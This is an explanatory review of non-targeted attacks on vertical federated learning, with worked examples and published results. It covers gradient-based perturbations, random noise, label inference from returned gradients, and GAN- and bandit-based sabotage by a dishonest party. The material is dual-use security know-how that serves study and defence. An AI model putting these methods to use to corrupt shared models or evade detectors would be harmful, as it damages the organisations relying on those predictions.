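# Non-targeted attacks on federated learning: adversarial perturbations, noisy samples and missing features

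## How a federated model can be damaged without a trigger

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several organisations or devices that keep their raw data to themselves. Because participants can't inspect each other's data, a dishonest one can spoil the shared model or its predictions, and the others can do little to check what it contributed. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to train or predict badly in general and does not care which wrong answers it gives. A targeted backdoor attack instead plants a pattern, called the trigger, so that the model gives one chosen label to every input containing it and treats all other inputs normally.

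How much harm one participant can do depends on what the participants send one another, which differs between the two main forms of federated learning.

### Horizontal and vertical federated learning

Google introduced federated learning in 2016 for mobile phones, according to the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023). One early use was next-word prediction, in which the model is trained on text that stays on the phones.

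In horizontal federated learning, clients hold different samples with the same features. For example, each phone holds its owner's sentences, but the sentences have the same format on every phone. The server sends out the current model, and each client trains it on local data and returns an update, meaning the changes to the model's weights. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round starts. The most common way to combine updates is to average them, a rule called FedAvg, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). After training, every client has a full copy of the model and uses it independently.

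In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same samples. Liu and colleagues give the example of a local bank and a local retailer, which have more reason to cooperate than to compete because they work in different industries. Suppose the bank wants to predict which customers will repay a loan. It knows their income, their balances and whether they repaid past loans. The retailer knows what the same people buy and how often. Both sets of data would help the prediction, but neither firm is allowed to hand over its records. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, has used vertical federated learning with an invoice agency to build risk models for business customers.

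The party that holds the labels (here the bank, which knows who repaid) is the active party. A party that supplies features but has no labels is a passive party. Sometimes the active party has no features and acts only as a server. The bank and the retailer each hold only part of the model, and every prediction needs both parts. Horizontal systems may have millions of clients, but a vertical system usually joins a handful of organisations, so a single bad party can account for half of it.

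### One training step

Before training, the parties must find the customers they share. They normally use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the common customer IDs and nothing about the other customers. Training then repeats the step below, which Liu and colleagues describe for K parties, where party K is the active one.

1. For a small batch of common customers, each party k runs its own features x_k through its local model G_k, which has weights θ_k. The result is an embedding, H_k = G_k(x_k; θ_k), a vector that the party sends to the active party in place of the raw features.
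2. The active party feeds all the embeddings into the top model F, which has weights ψ, and obtains a prediction ŷ = F(H_1, …, H_K; ψ). It compares ŷ with the true label y and computes the loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
3. The active party updates the top model, ψ ← ψ − η₁ ∂ℓ/∂ψ, where η₁ is a learning rate. It also computes ∂ℓ/∂H_k for each party and sends it back. This gradient tells party k how the loss would change if its embedding moved a little.
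4. Party k carries the calculation through its own model by the chain rule, ∂ℓ/∂θ_k = Σ_i (∂ℓ/∂H_{i,k}) (∂H_{i,k}/∂θ_k), summing over the samples i in the batch, and updates θ_k ← θ_k − η₂ ∂ℓ/∂θ_k.

The retailer never receives the labels or the bank's features, and the bank never receives a shopping record.

The top model may be trainable or fixed. A trainable one is typically a small neural network, an arrangement Liu and colleagues call splitVFL. In the fixed arrangement, which they call aggVFL, the top model has no weights ψ to update in step 3 and only aggregates what the parties send, for instance by adding the contributions and passing the sum through a sigmoid function. If an attack leaves one party's embeddings with no information, a trainable top model can learn during training to rely less on that party. A fixed top model cannot, but the other parties' local models can still adjust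 to compensate.

This example uses a fixed top model and one customer, who repaid, so the true class is 1. The bank's local model contributes 0.4. The retailer has two features for this customer, 0.9 and 0.1, with weights 1 and −2, so it contributes 1 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. The contributions sum to 1.1. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns 1.1 into 0.75, which is the probability the joint model gives the true class.

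The usual cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, and its gradient with respect to the sum is the prediction minus the label, or 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Each contribution enters the sum unchanged, so the bank sends −0.25 back to the retailer. The minus sign means a larger contribution would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 1, one step would move an honest retailer's weights to 1.225 and −1.975 and raise its contribution from 0.7 to about 0.9.

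### Inference, when no gradient returns

Once the model is in use, only the forward half of the training step runs. The bank sends a customer's ID, the retailer returns an embedding, and the bank computes a prediction. The bank has no label yet, because it will learn only in a year or two whether the customer repays, so it cannot compute a loss or a gradient.

A bad embedding sent during training can alter every party's weights, while one sent at inference spoils only one prediction. An attacker at inference also gets no signal showing whether the last attempt raised the loss.

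A vertical party can do damage for as long as the model is in service, because it supplies part of every prediction. A horizontal client that misbehaves can no longer affect the others once they have their copies of the model. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, add that the active party cannot easily expel a suspect, because removing one party usually means rebuilding the whole system.

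Commercial practice increases the risk. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that screens card transactions for fraud with a payment provider's help. The bank pays for each query and must approve or decline each transaction within a tight time limit. With ordinary vertical federated learning, the bank cannot verify that the provider ran the agreed model on the real data.

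### The attacker's aim, and the moment of attack

The line between a non-targeted attack and a targeted backdoor runs through the attacker's objective. Liu and colleagues write the targeted objective as a sum to be minimised:

(1/N_cln) Σ ℓ(ŷ_i, y_i) + (1/N_poi) Σ ℓ(ŷ_i, τ)

The first term keeps predictions on the N_cln clean samples correct. The second pulls predictions on the N_poi poisoned samples towards τ, a label the attacker chooses. A backdoor attacker therefore wants high main-task accuracy, meaning accuracy on the task the parties built the model for, because it keeps the backdoor hidden. A non-targeted attacker has no target label τ and wants to increase the ordinary loss.

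The presence or absence of a trigger does not reliably distinguish targeted from non-targeted attacks. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) presents a backdoor for vertical federated learning that works without a trigger, but it is still targeted because the attacker chooses the model's answer. A targeted attack can also look non-targeted to someone who sees only the accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues ran VILLAIN, a published backdoor, on a dataset with 18 classes, main-task accuracy fell from 63% to 12%, and the backdoor almost never produced the attacker's chosen label.

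Both targeted and non-targeted attacks can take place during training or at inference. *VTarbel* (2025), for example, describes attacks that force a chosen label at inference without altering the training data. Huang and colleagues' attack also takes place at inference, but it aims only to make the active party's predictions wrong.

They argue that an attacker is harder to detect if it trains honestly and tampers with features only afterwards. Disrupting training requires altering features over a long period, which shifts the statistics of embeddings and gradients enough for an anomaly detector to flag. The argument is convincing if the attacker tampers with only an occasional query, but weaker if it tampers with every query. The active party can then compare the new embeddings with those it received in training, so detection depends on how closely the false embeddings resemble the true ones.

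### Three forms under an odd name

Liu and colleagues name three ways of mounting a non-targeted attack in vertical federated learning:

- **Adversarial samples.** The attacker changes its features by a small amount in the direction that the gradient shows will raise the loss.
- **Noisy samples.** The change is random and involves no gradient.
- **Missing features.** A passive party's embedding does not reach the active party, which must predict without it. The survey describes this one as a simulation of an unstable network, so it may have no attacker behind it at all.

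The survey classifies adversarial perturbations, noisy samples and missing features as "non-targeted backdoor attacks", which is confusing because none of them plants a trigger or opens a hidden way in. It uses "backdoor attacks" for all attacks that mislead the model or harm its performance, as distinct from attacks that steal private data, and divides them by whether the attacker has a definite target. It compares the non-targeted kind to Byzantine attacks, in which a participant in horizontal federated learning may send the server anything.

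*Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, a later survey by Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), has a clearer scheme. It calls the whole group destructive attacks and splits it into backdoor attacks and poison attacks. Poison attacks include adding noise to the raw data and shuffling customer IDs so that records no longer match. The term "poison" is still imprecise, because it normally suggests an attack during training, and the survey also applies it to one that corrupts parties at inference. "Non-targeted attack" describes the attacker's goal without specifying when the attack happens.

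The three-way division is also less settled than its wide use might suggest. In the survey's summary table, the non-targeted rows are adversarial attacks, missing features and Graph-Fraudster, an attack on models that work on graphs. Noisy samples have no row. The table assigns the first two to training and only Graph-Fraudster to inference. The mechanisms don't require this split, since a network can fail during a loan decision as easily as during training, and Huang and colleagues perturb features at inference. The three forms are best understood as things that can go wrong with an embedding during either training or inference.

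### What the attacker knows and controls

Research on these attacks nearly always assumes that the attacker is a passive party. *HASSLE* (2025), a paper on hijacking vertical models, explains that the active party does not need an attack because it produces the final output and could trivially change it.

The passive party fully controls its own features and local model, so it can falsify the features, alter the model's weights, or skip both and send any vector as an embedding. Zhao and colleagues note that sending an arbitrary vector avoids the limits on real inputs, such as the valid range of a pixel. The passive party cannot alter the bank's features, the bank's local model or the top model.

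How much the passive party sees of the gradients depends on the protocol. In the basic version that Liu and colleagues describe, embeddings and gradients are sent unencrypted, and the passive party receives a gradient for every sample. A stricter version encrypts them in transit, and the party learns only the gradient of its own weights for a whole batch. In the strictest version, the party receives its finished local model and no other information from training. This encryption protects privacy but does little against sabotage, because it preserves the result of the computation whatever the attacker puts in. A party can also withhold a ciphertext as easily as an unencrypted vector, and the survey lists the missing-feature attack as one that works even when the entire training protocol is encrypted.

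The passive party is not supposed to learn the labels, but it can infer them from the gradients it receives. In the example of the bank and the retailer, the retailer received −0.25. If the customer had defaulted, the label would have been 0 and the gradient 0.75 − 0 = +0.75. With a sigmoid on top, the sign alone therefore reveals the label. With several classes and a fixed softmax, the gradient is a vector in which only the element for the true class has the opposite sign to the rest. Liu and colleagues report that an attacker can recover labels this way with up to 100% accuracy, and that in two-class problems the size or direction of the gradient can reveal the label even when the top model is trainable.

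Researchers disagree about how much of this to grant an attacker. Huang and colleagues assume that it has inferred some labels during training, 10% of them in their experiments, and used them to train a stand-in for the top model. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) lists labels, a group of samples from the target class, and the joint model's output probabilities as background knowledge the adversary may have. Zhao and colleagues reject most of these assumptions. They argue that the active party has no duty to tell anyone what the task is, so a passive party may not know how many classes exist, let alone what they mean, and that it has no access to the output probabilities. They also found the leaks unstable, with gradients separating the classes only early in training and embeddings only later, once the local model had learned something useful. Under their stricter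 assumptions, none of the published backdoor attacks they reviewed is feasible.

Their objection is weaker against non-targeted attacks. A retailer must know which class means "will repay" to force that answer, but it doesn't need to know this to make the bank's predictions worse. During training, the returned gradient already shows which changes raise the loss. At inference the retailer no longer receives a gradient, so a precise attack does require something like the stand-in model, built on the inferred labels. Sending random noise or sending nothing requires neither labels nor gradients at any stage.

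Most of these attackers do not need other parties' data. One exception is an inference attack in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which uses inputs that override everyone else's features to force a chosen output. It assumes the attacker has a few samples from another party, so a retailer attempting it would first need to obtain some of the bank's records.

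## Perturbations computed from the gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that raises the loss. The usual way to find one with little computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for adversarial samples in vertical federated learning. The formula requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Anyone who holds the whole model and the label can compute that gradient, but a passive party such as the retailer has no labels and holds only part of the model.

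### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker may change every feature, but none by more than ε. The attacker does the most damage by moving each feature by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score the wrong way, which depends only on the sign of the feature's weight. The score then changes by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|). If the model has n features and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the change is εmn.

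The limit on the perturbation applies to each feature separately, so the total effect grows with the number of features. Thousands of invisible changes to a photograph's pixels can add up to a large change in the model's score.

A neural network isn't linear, but for a small change η its loss is roughly linear:

ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + η · ∂ℓ/∂x

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the FGSM formula:

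x′ = x + ε sign(∂ℓ/∂x)

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each element, +1 or −1. For logistic regression, the formula gives the worst perturbation possible within the limit. For a neural network, it gives an approximation, which Goodfellow and colleagues argued is a good one because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

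Their tests supported this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the test images perturbed with an ε of 0.25, and a stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4%. The error rate of a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. The models were from 2014 and unprotected, and the attacker had full access to them.

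One large step can overshoot if the gradient changes direction along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an iterated version by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the total change to ε. It produces stronger attacks than the single step, except on a linear model, where the signs of the gradient never change.

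*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted attack that uses nearly the same formula, except that the attacker replaces the true label with a chosen label t and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. This moves the input towards t, whereas the non-targeted version moves it away from the true label without specifying which wrong label the model should predict.

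### How a passive party gets the gradient

In training, an honest passive party uses the returned gradient to update the weights of its local model. An attacker can also carry that gradient back to its features by the chain rule:

∂ℓ/∂x_k = (∂H_k/∂x_k)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂H_k

The bank supplies the last factor, and the retailer computes the other from its own model. The retailer needs no label, because the bank has already used the label to compute the gradient it returns.

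In the running example, the retailer has features (0.9, 0.1) and weights (1, −2), and the bank returns −0.25. The gradient with respect to the features is −0.25 × (1, −2) = (−0.25, 0.5), so FGSM lowers the first feature and raises the second. With ε = 0.4, the features become (0.5, 0.5). The retailer's contribution falls from 0.7 to −0.5 and the sum from 1.1 to −0.1. This lowers the probability of repayment from 0.75 to 0.475 and flips the prediction.

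With ε = 0.3 the features become (0.6, 0.4) and the sum falls to 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, so the prediction stays correct. Each unit of ε lowers the sum by |1| + |−2| = 3, so the retailer needs an ε above 1.1/3, or about 0.37, to change the prediction. That is a large change for features that run from 0 to 1. If the retailer had 100 features with the same average absolute weight, an ε of less than 0.01 would be enough.

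The retailer receives the gradient for a customer only after sending that customer's embedding, so it must store the gradient until the customer comes up again, usually in the next pass over the data. By then the weights have changed. This hardly matters in a two-class model with a fixed sigmoid, because the prediction minus the label is always negative for a customer who repaid, and the retailer knows its own current weights. But with a trainable top model, an old gradient may point in the wrong direction. The delay is a bigger problem for the iterated version, because every extra step needs a fresh gradient from the bank.

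The retailer also needs a separate gradient for each customer, which encryption can hide. Under the stricter protocol that Liu and colleagues describe, the retailer sees only the gradient of its weights for a whole batch. For a linear local model, this is Σ_i g_i x_i, where g_i is the hidden gradient for customer i. A retailer with two features gets only two equations for the 64 unknown gradients in a batch of 64 customers, so it can't tell which customers' features to push up and which to push down.

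Liu and colleagues describe one way around this for linear models, called residue reconstruction, in which the attacker searches for the values of g_i that best reproduce the batch total. If the attacker has fewer independent features than there are customers in the batch, many different answers fit equally well. The survey also lists a countermeasure, which inserts zeros at random positions among the encrypted gradients so that the reconstruction comes out wrong. Encryption therefore blocks the direct attack, but parties with many features and small batches can still attempt this one.

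Targeted attacks also use the returned gradient. *HASSLE* starts from the embedding of a sample with the target label, repeatedly submits it in place of other target-label embeddings, and uses the returned gradients to move it deeper into the region the top model assigns to that label. This attacker must know which samples have the target label, whereas a non-targeted attacker only has to raise the loss, which it does by moving each embedding in the direction of the gradient it receives.

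### When sabotage makes the model better

Adversarial training, a standard defence, also trains a model on FGSM samples with their correct labels. A retailer that perturbs its training features may therefore strengthen the joint model, because the bank still supplies the correct label for each customer.

In the running example, the retailer sends the contribution for (0.5, 0.5), and the bank predicts 0.475 for a customer who repaid. The bank returns the gradient, 0.475 − 1 = −0.525. With a learning rate of 1, the retailer's weights move to about 1.26 and −1.74. On the customer's true features, these weights contribute about 0.96, compared with about 0.9 after an honest step, so the attack has improved the model for this customer.

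Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect on a real task. Training a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM samples reduced its error on clean MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. Its error on FGSM samples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Liu and colleagues' survey classifies adversarial samples as a training-phase attack and cites two works for the attack's effectiveness. One is RVFR, a 2021 defence for vertical federated learning. The other, by Goodfellow and colleagues, tested models trained in one place, with no parties and no exchange of embeddings. It measured damage from perturbing test images, and training on perturbed images improved the model. Goodfellow and colleagues' paper is good evidence for an attack at inference, but it can't support the survey's classification or show that perturbed samples damage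 vertical training.

Perturbed training data can still do harm, depending mostly on the size of the perturbation. A second customer, for example, defaulted and has features (0.1, 0.9). FGSM moves this customer in the opposite direction, so at ε = 0.4 both customers end up at (0.5, 0.5). The retailer's features no longer distinguish them, so the joint model can do no better on these two than the bank's data alone allows.

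At ε = 0.5, the customer who repaid is at (0.4, 0.6) and the one who defaulted is at (0.6, 0.4), so they have moved past each other. If the retailer keeps these false features fixed throughout training, the model will learn the reverse of the true relationship and will then predict wrongly from the retailer's true features at inference. The retailer must keep the false features fixed because the FGSM perturbation reverses direction once the weights change sign.

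The effect of adversarial training also depends on the model's capacity. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on FGSM samples amounts to subtracting ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) from the margin by which the model gets each sample right. A model that fits the data well can make its margins large enough for the subtraction to stop mattering, but one that already underfits will underfit more. This is a realistic concern for the many vertical systems in Liu and colleagues' survey that use logistic regression.

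A saboteur can leave out the clean samples that a defender keeps in adversarial training, and can use a much larger ε than the defender, who chooses it to suit the task. The evidence for slower convergence is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error on clean validation images became almost flat while the error on perturbed ones kept changing, so they used the error on perturbed images to decide when to stop training. This suggests that training took longer, though the final model was still better.

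Any robustness the joint model gains by accident may also protect against only some attacks. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that models trained on FGSM samples resist attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks computed without those gradients. The cause is gradient masking. Training makes the gradient near each sample a poor guide to perturbations that fool the model, but an attacker can still find such perturbations by computing them on a different model.

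### P-GAN and perturbed training data

In *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning*, Chen, Zan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a passive party perturbing part of its training data. In their attack, P-GAN, the attacker builds a stand-in for the joint model and trains a second network to produce perturbations that fool the stand-in, rather than using the returned gradient to perturb samples one by one.

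The stand-in starts as the attacker's own local model after five passes over the data, with an added classification layer. The attacker fine-tunes it on its own features and a few labels, which Chen, Zan and colleagues assume the attacker can infer during training. The attacker also uses a technique called FixMatch to learn from unlabelled images. When the stand-in confidently labels a lightly altered copy of an image, FixMatch trains it to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. With labels for 160 of the 50,000 or more training images, the stand-in correctly classified 63% of test images in MNIST, 68% in CIFAR-10 and 59% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With only 10 labels, the figures were 51%, 54% and 43%.

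The attacker then trains a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces perturbations and a discriminator is trained to distinguish perturbed data from clean data. The generator's loss rewards fooling the stand-in and the discriminator. It also penalises large perturbations, but there is no hard limit on their size, such as ε.

In the main experiment, two parties each held half of every image, and the attacker poisoned 20% of its local data. The table gives the joint model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The comparisons were VILLAIN and LRA, a label-replacement attack. The filter is a defence that Chen, Zan and colleagues propose in the same paper.

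| Training condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.725 |
| P-GAN | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.596 |
| LRA | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.608 |
| VILLAIN | 0.903 | 0.826 | 0.629 |
| P-GAN with filter | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.642 |

P-GAN lowered the joint model's F1 score by 13 to 15 points, so perturbed training features can do real damage. Its lead over the other attacks is less meaningful. It beat LRA by only 1 to 3 points, and lowering F1 more than VILLAIN does is a weak test because VILLAIN is a backdoor attack, which should leave ordinary predictions intact.

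*PoiCGAN* (2026), like P-GAN, generates its poisoned samples with an adversarial network, but it is a targeted attack on federated industrial image classification. It reports a loss of less than 8.87% in main-task accuracy as evidence of stealth, whereas a loss that small would count as a weaker attack for P-GAN, which aims to lower accuracy.

P-GAN's results are the opposite of those of Goodfellow and colleagues, and several differences could explain why. Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed each perturbation against the current model, capped its size and paired the perturbed image with a clean copy. P-GAN's generator learns from a separate stand-in model, and only a penalty limits the size of its perturbations. Neither experiment tests these differences separately, so P-GAN's figures shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the damage FGSM would do in vertical training.

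The active party runs the filter, which groups the embeddings by their true label and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If the autoencoder reconstructs an embedding badly, the active party drops that sample from training. Filtering recovered about three-fifths of the lost F1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only about a third on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues caution that the filter may work less well when a large share of the data is poisoned.

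An attacker can also make the attack harder to detect by accepting less damage. When Chen, Zan and colleagues increased the penalty on large perturbations on MNIST, P-GAN did less harm, but the filter caught less of the attack. Performance fell as the attacker's share of the features grew, and stayed low once the attacker controlled more than half.

### Attacks at inference

At inference the bank returns no gradient, but the retailer can attack without one if the top model is simple enough. If the bank only adds the contributions and applies a sigmoid, the retailer can tell from its own weights how to raise or lower its contribution, and it can guess from the contribution's sign which way to push. If the contribution is 0.7, for example, the retailer guesses that the prediction should be the positive class and pushes the contribution below zero. It will sometimes guess wrong and improve a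 bad prediction, but if its features are informative, it will worsen predictions more often than it improves them.

A trainable top model hides this relationship, so the attacker needs a substitute model, as in Huang and colleagues' 2025 attack. The approach relies on the fact that perturbations computed on one model often work on another. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM samples on their adversarially trained network, the original network misclassified 40.9% of them.

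#### Graph-Fraudster

*Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attacks vertical models that work on graphs, where each customer is a node and links between nodes might represent transactions. A graph neural network computes a customer's embedding partly from its neighbours, so the attacker can change the embedding by adding or deleting links, without changing the customer's own features.

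Their attacker is a passive party that knows the structure of the server's model but not its weights. It can query the trained server and see the class probabilities, and it can alter only its own graph. The attack has three stages:

1. **Stealing embeddings.** A generator network takes random noise and the attacker's own embeddings and produces guesses at the other parties' embeddings. The attacker adjusts the generator until its guesses give the same probabilities as the real embeddings.
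2. **Adding noise.** The attacker uses the stolen embeddings to build a shadow model of the server, then looks for noise in the embeddings that confuses it.
3. **Changing links.** With the noisy embeddings as a guide, the attacker computes a gradient for pairs of nodes and uses it to choose which links to add or delete.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on five graph datasets. They report that it outperformed three attacks adapted from ordinary graph models and remained a threat under two defences. They chose to alter links rather than features because changing a link affects every dimension of a node's embedding, while changing a feature affects only a few.

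Their scenario also shows why an attacker might perturb its data instead of falsifying the embedding directly. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* notes that optimising an embedding is typically easier, because embeddings are continuous and real features often aren't. But only someone who controls what the party transmits can falsify an embedding. A customer who wants a better credit rating can add transactions, and the party's uncompromised local model will turn them into a misleading embedding.

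#### Choosing which parties to corrupt

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, studied an outside attacker that can read, change and resend messages on the channels between the parties and the server. The attacker knows nothing about the models or the test data, but it sees the probabilities the server returns. It can corrupt only a limited number of channels at once.

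Without a gradient, the attacker estimates one from repeated queries. It adds small random changes to an embedding, sees how each affects the loss, and combines the results:

∂L/∂η ≈ (1/σn) Σ_j δ_j L(η + σδ_j)

Here η is the current perturbation, the δ_j are n random directions and σ sets the size of the trial changes. In the running example, an attacker on the retailer's channel could try contributions of 0.8 and 0.6 in place of 0.7. The returned probabilities are 0.769 and 0.731, which give losses of 0.263 and 0.313. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives −0.25, the same gradient the bank sent during training. The attacker doesn't need the true label, because it can push away from the model's original prediction instead.

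The attacker then has to choose which channels to corrupt, since some parties influence the prediction more than others. With seven parties and two channels to corrupt, there are 21 possible pairs. Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pair is a machine, and its payout is the share of samples whose prediction the attack changes.

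A standard solution, Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate of each pair's reward and of its uncertainty. Each round, it draws a random value for each pair from these estimates and plays the pair with the highest draw, so uncertain pairs can still be chosen. In Yao and colleagues' version, the attacker stops considering a pair if its best results so far fall short of the leading pair's average. They prove that the expected number of rounds wasted on each such pair stays bounded, whereas under plain Thompson sampling it can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

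The tests used six datasets: credit records, two sets of small images, film reviews, a text-classification set called Real-Sim, and Caltech-7, which has several descriptions of each image. Six to ten parties shared the features. The attacker could query the server up to 2,000 times per sample and, in the default setting, change each element of an embedding by up to 30% of the embedding's range. The non-targeted attack succeeded on 41% to 99% of samples, depending on the dataset.

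These are success rates, which don't translate directly into lost accuracy. Yao and colleagues count a success when the prediction moves away from a specified label, which may be the model's original prediction. If that prediction was already wrong, changing it doesn't reduce accuracy and may correct the error. The figures also cover only the attacked samples.

Some common defences worked better than others. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with the perturbation limited to 10% of the range, adding random noise and taking a majority vote barely reduced the attack's success rate, and dropout in the top model did little either. An autoencoder that pulled embeddings back towards their normal patterns cut the success rate by 35% to 72%.

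The attack's access assumptions are probably its weakest part. Yao and colleagues justify repeated queries by noting that a server may need them when messages get lost. But a bank that pays for each query and must decide quickly has little reason to allow 2,000 attempts on one customer. The bank could also keep the probabilities to itself, as Zhao and colleagues assume it would. Authenticating the messages would stop an outsider from altering them, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest retailer from signing a false embedding.

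## Random noise, mismatched records and flipped features

A passive party can corrupt its data without computing or estimating a gradient. It can add random numbers to its features, send one customer's record under another customer's ID, or reverse the sign of its embedding. These attacks work at inference and under encryption, where a gradient is hard to obtain. The damage depends on whether the corruption is random or follows a pattern, and on whether the party behaves the same way during training and inference.

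### The noisy-sample attack

Zou, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Mutual Information Regularization for Vertical Federated Learning*, define the noisy-sample attack. The passive party picks some of its samples at random and replaces each one, x_i, with

x_i′ = x_i + δ

where δ is random noise. It leaves its other samples alone. The definition does not fix the distribution or the size of δ. Zou, Liu and Zhang also write down a goal for the attacker, which is that the joint model should give each noisy sample some label other than the true one. But the attacker draws δ without consulting the model, so it can't tell whether a particular draw will serve that goal.

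Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, give a concrete version. VFLAIR is an open-source library that runs 11 attacks and 8 defences for vertical federated learning under common conditions. Its passive party trains honestly, then randomly selects 1% of the test samples and adds noise drawn from N(0, 2), a normal distribution with a mean of zero. (An appendix on the library's workflow groups this attack with those that take place in training, but the experimental settings put it at inference.)

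The notation leaves it unclear whether 2 is the variance or the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is either 1.41 or 2. VFLAIR scales raw features to between 0 and 1, so either value is larger than a feature's whole range. The noise pushes a feature at 0.5 outside that range about 72% of the time with the smaller value and 80% with the larger. Anyone who saw the raw features would notice this, but the active party sees only embeddings.

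Because the noise affects 1% of the samples, it can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Any measure of its strength must use only the noisy samples.

### Noise and FGSM at equal size

Noise needs to be this large because it is a weak attack for its size. Suppose an attacker changes each feature by either +ε or −ε and tosses a coin for the sign. In a linear model, the score changes by ε(±w_1 ± … ± w_n). The average change is zero. Each term has a variance of ε²w_i², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the change is

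ε √(w_1² + … + w_n²)

or ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights. FGSM, which chooses every sign to do harm, shifts the score by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

With 100 features, weights of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, FGSM shifts the score by 1.0. In the random version, most of the changes cancel out, so the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and half the time it helps the model. For n equal weights, FGSM's shift is √n times the random version's standard deviation, or 100 times with 10,000 features.

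In the running example the retailer has only two features, so noise does comparatively well. The features are (0.9, 0.1), the weights are (1, −2), the bank contributes 0.4, and the joint model gives the true class a probability of 0.75. With ε = 0.4 there are four equally likely sign patterns:

| Change to the two features | Sum of contributions | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
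| +0.4, −0.4 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| −0.4, +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| −0.4, −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Only the third pattern, the one FGSM produces, flips the prediction. Two of the others make the model more confident in the right answer. Random noise still raises the average loss, from 0.29 to 0.36, because the loss curve bends upwards, so a bad draw raises the loss more than a good draw lowers it. FGSM raises the loss to 0.74.

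An attacker can partly compensate with larger noise. With the same 100 weights of 0.1 and a customer whose total score is 1.1, noise at VFLAIR's strength gives the score a standard deviation of 1.41 or 2, which flips the prediction 22% or 29% of the time. FGSM would flip it every time with any ε above 0.11. However large the noise, it can't flip a correct two-class prediction of this kind more than half the time, because it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Very strong noise therefore reduces accuracy on the affected customers to about 50%, while a precise attack can reduce it to zero.

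### Noise during training

If a party's features are noisy while the model is learning, the model has a reason to give them less weight. Linear regression shows by how much. Suppose the quantity to predict depends on a feature x with a true weight β, and the party reports x + u, where the noise u is independent of everything else. The fitted weight is the covariance between the reported feature and the target, divided by the variance of the reported feature:

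fitted weight = β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Statisticians call this attenuation. The fitted weight is half the true one if the noise has the same variance as the feature, and a quarter if the noise has three times the variance.

Adding strong noise to a small share of samples can substantially reduce a fitted weight in linear regression. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.083. If a party added VFLAIR's noise to 1% of its training samples, the noise variance averaged over all samples would be 0.02 or 0.04, and the fitted weight would fall to 81% or 68% of its true value. With noise on every sample, it would fall to 4% or 2%. Linear regression is especially sensitive to a few extreme values, so these figures should not be applied to a classifier.

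The smaller weight limits the harm. Suppose the target is exactly 2x, x has a variance of 1, and only the retailer knows x. The table gives the model's mean squared error.

| The retailer's conduct | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy in training, honest in use | 1 | 2.25 |
| Noisy in training and in use | 2 | 3 |
| Honest in training, noisy in use | 4 | 12 |
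| No retailer at all | 4 | 4 |

A retailer that sends noisy data from the start leaves the bank no worse off than it would be without a retailer, but one that trains honestly and adds noise afterwards can do far more damage, because the model has learned to rely on its input. An attacker therefore has another reason to wait until inference, besides the lower risk of detection that Huang and colleagues describe.

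The protection works only if training reduces the weight on the retailer's features. A trainable top model can do this. If the top model is fixed, those weights are in the retailer's local model, where a saboteur can freeze them. The bank's local model can then adjust to the average of what the retailer sends, but it can't cancel unpredictable noise. Zou, Liu and Zhang used a fixed softmax as the top model in their tests of non-targeted attacks, and say they did so to make the attacks stronger.

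#### Lost information and failed convergence

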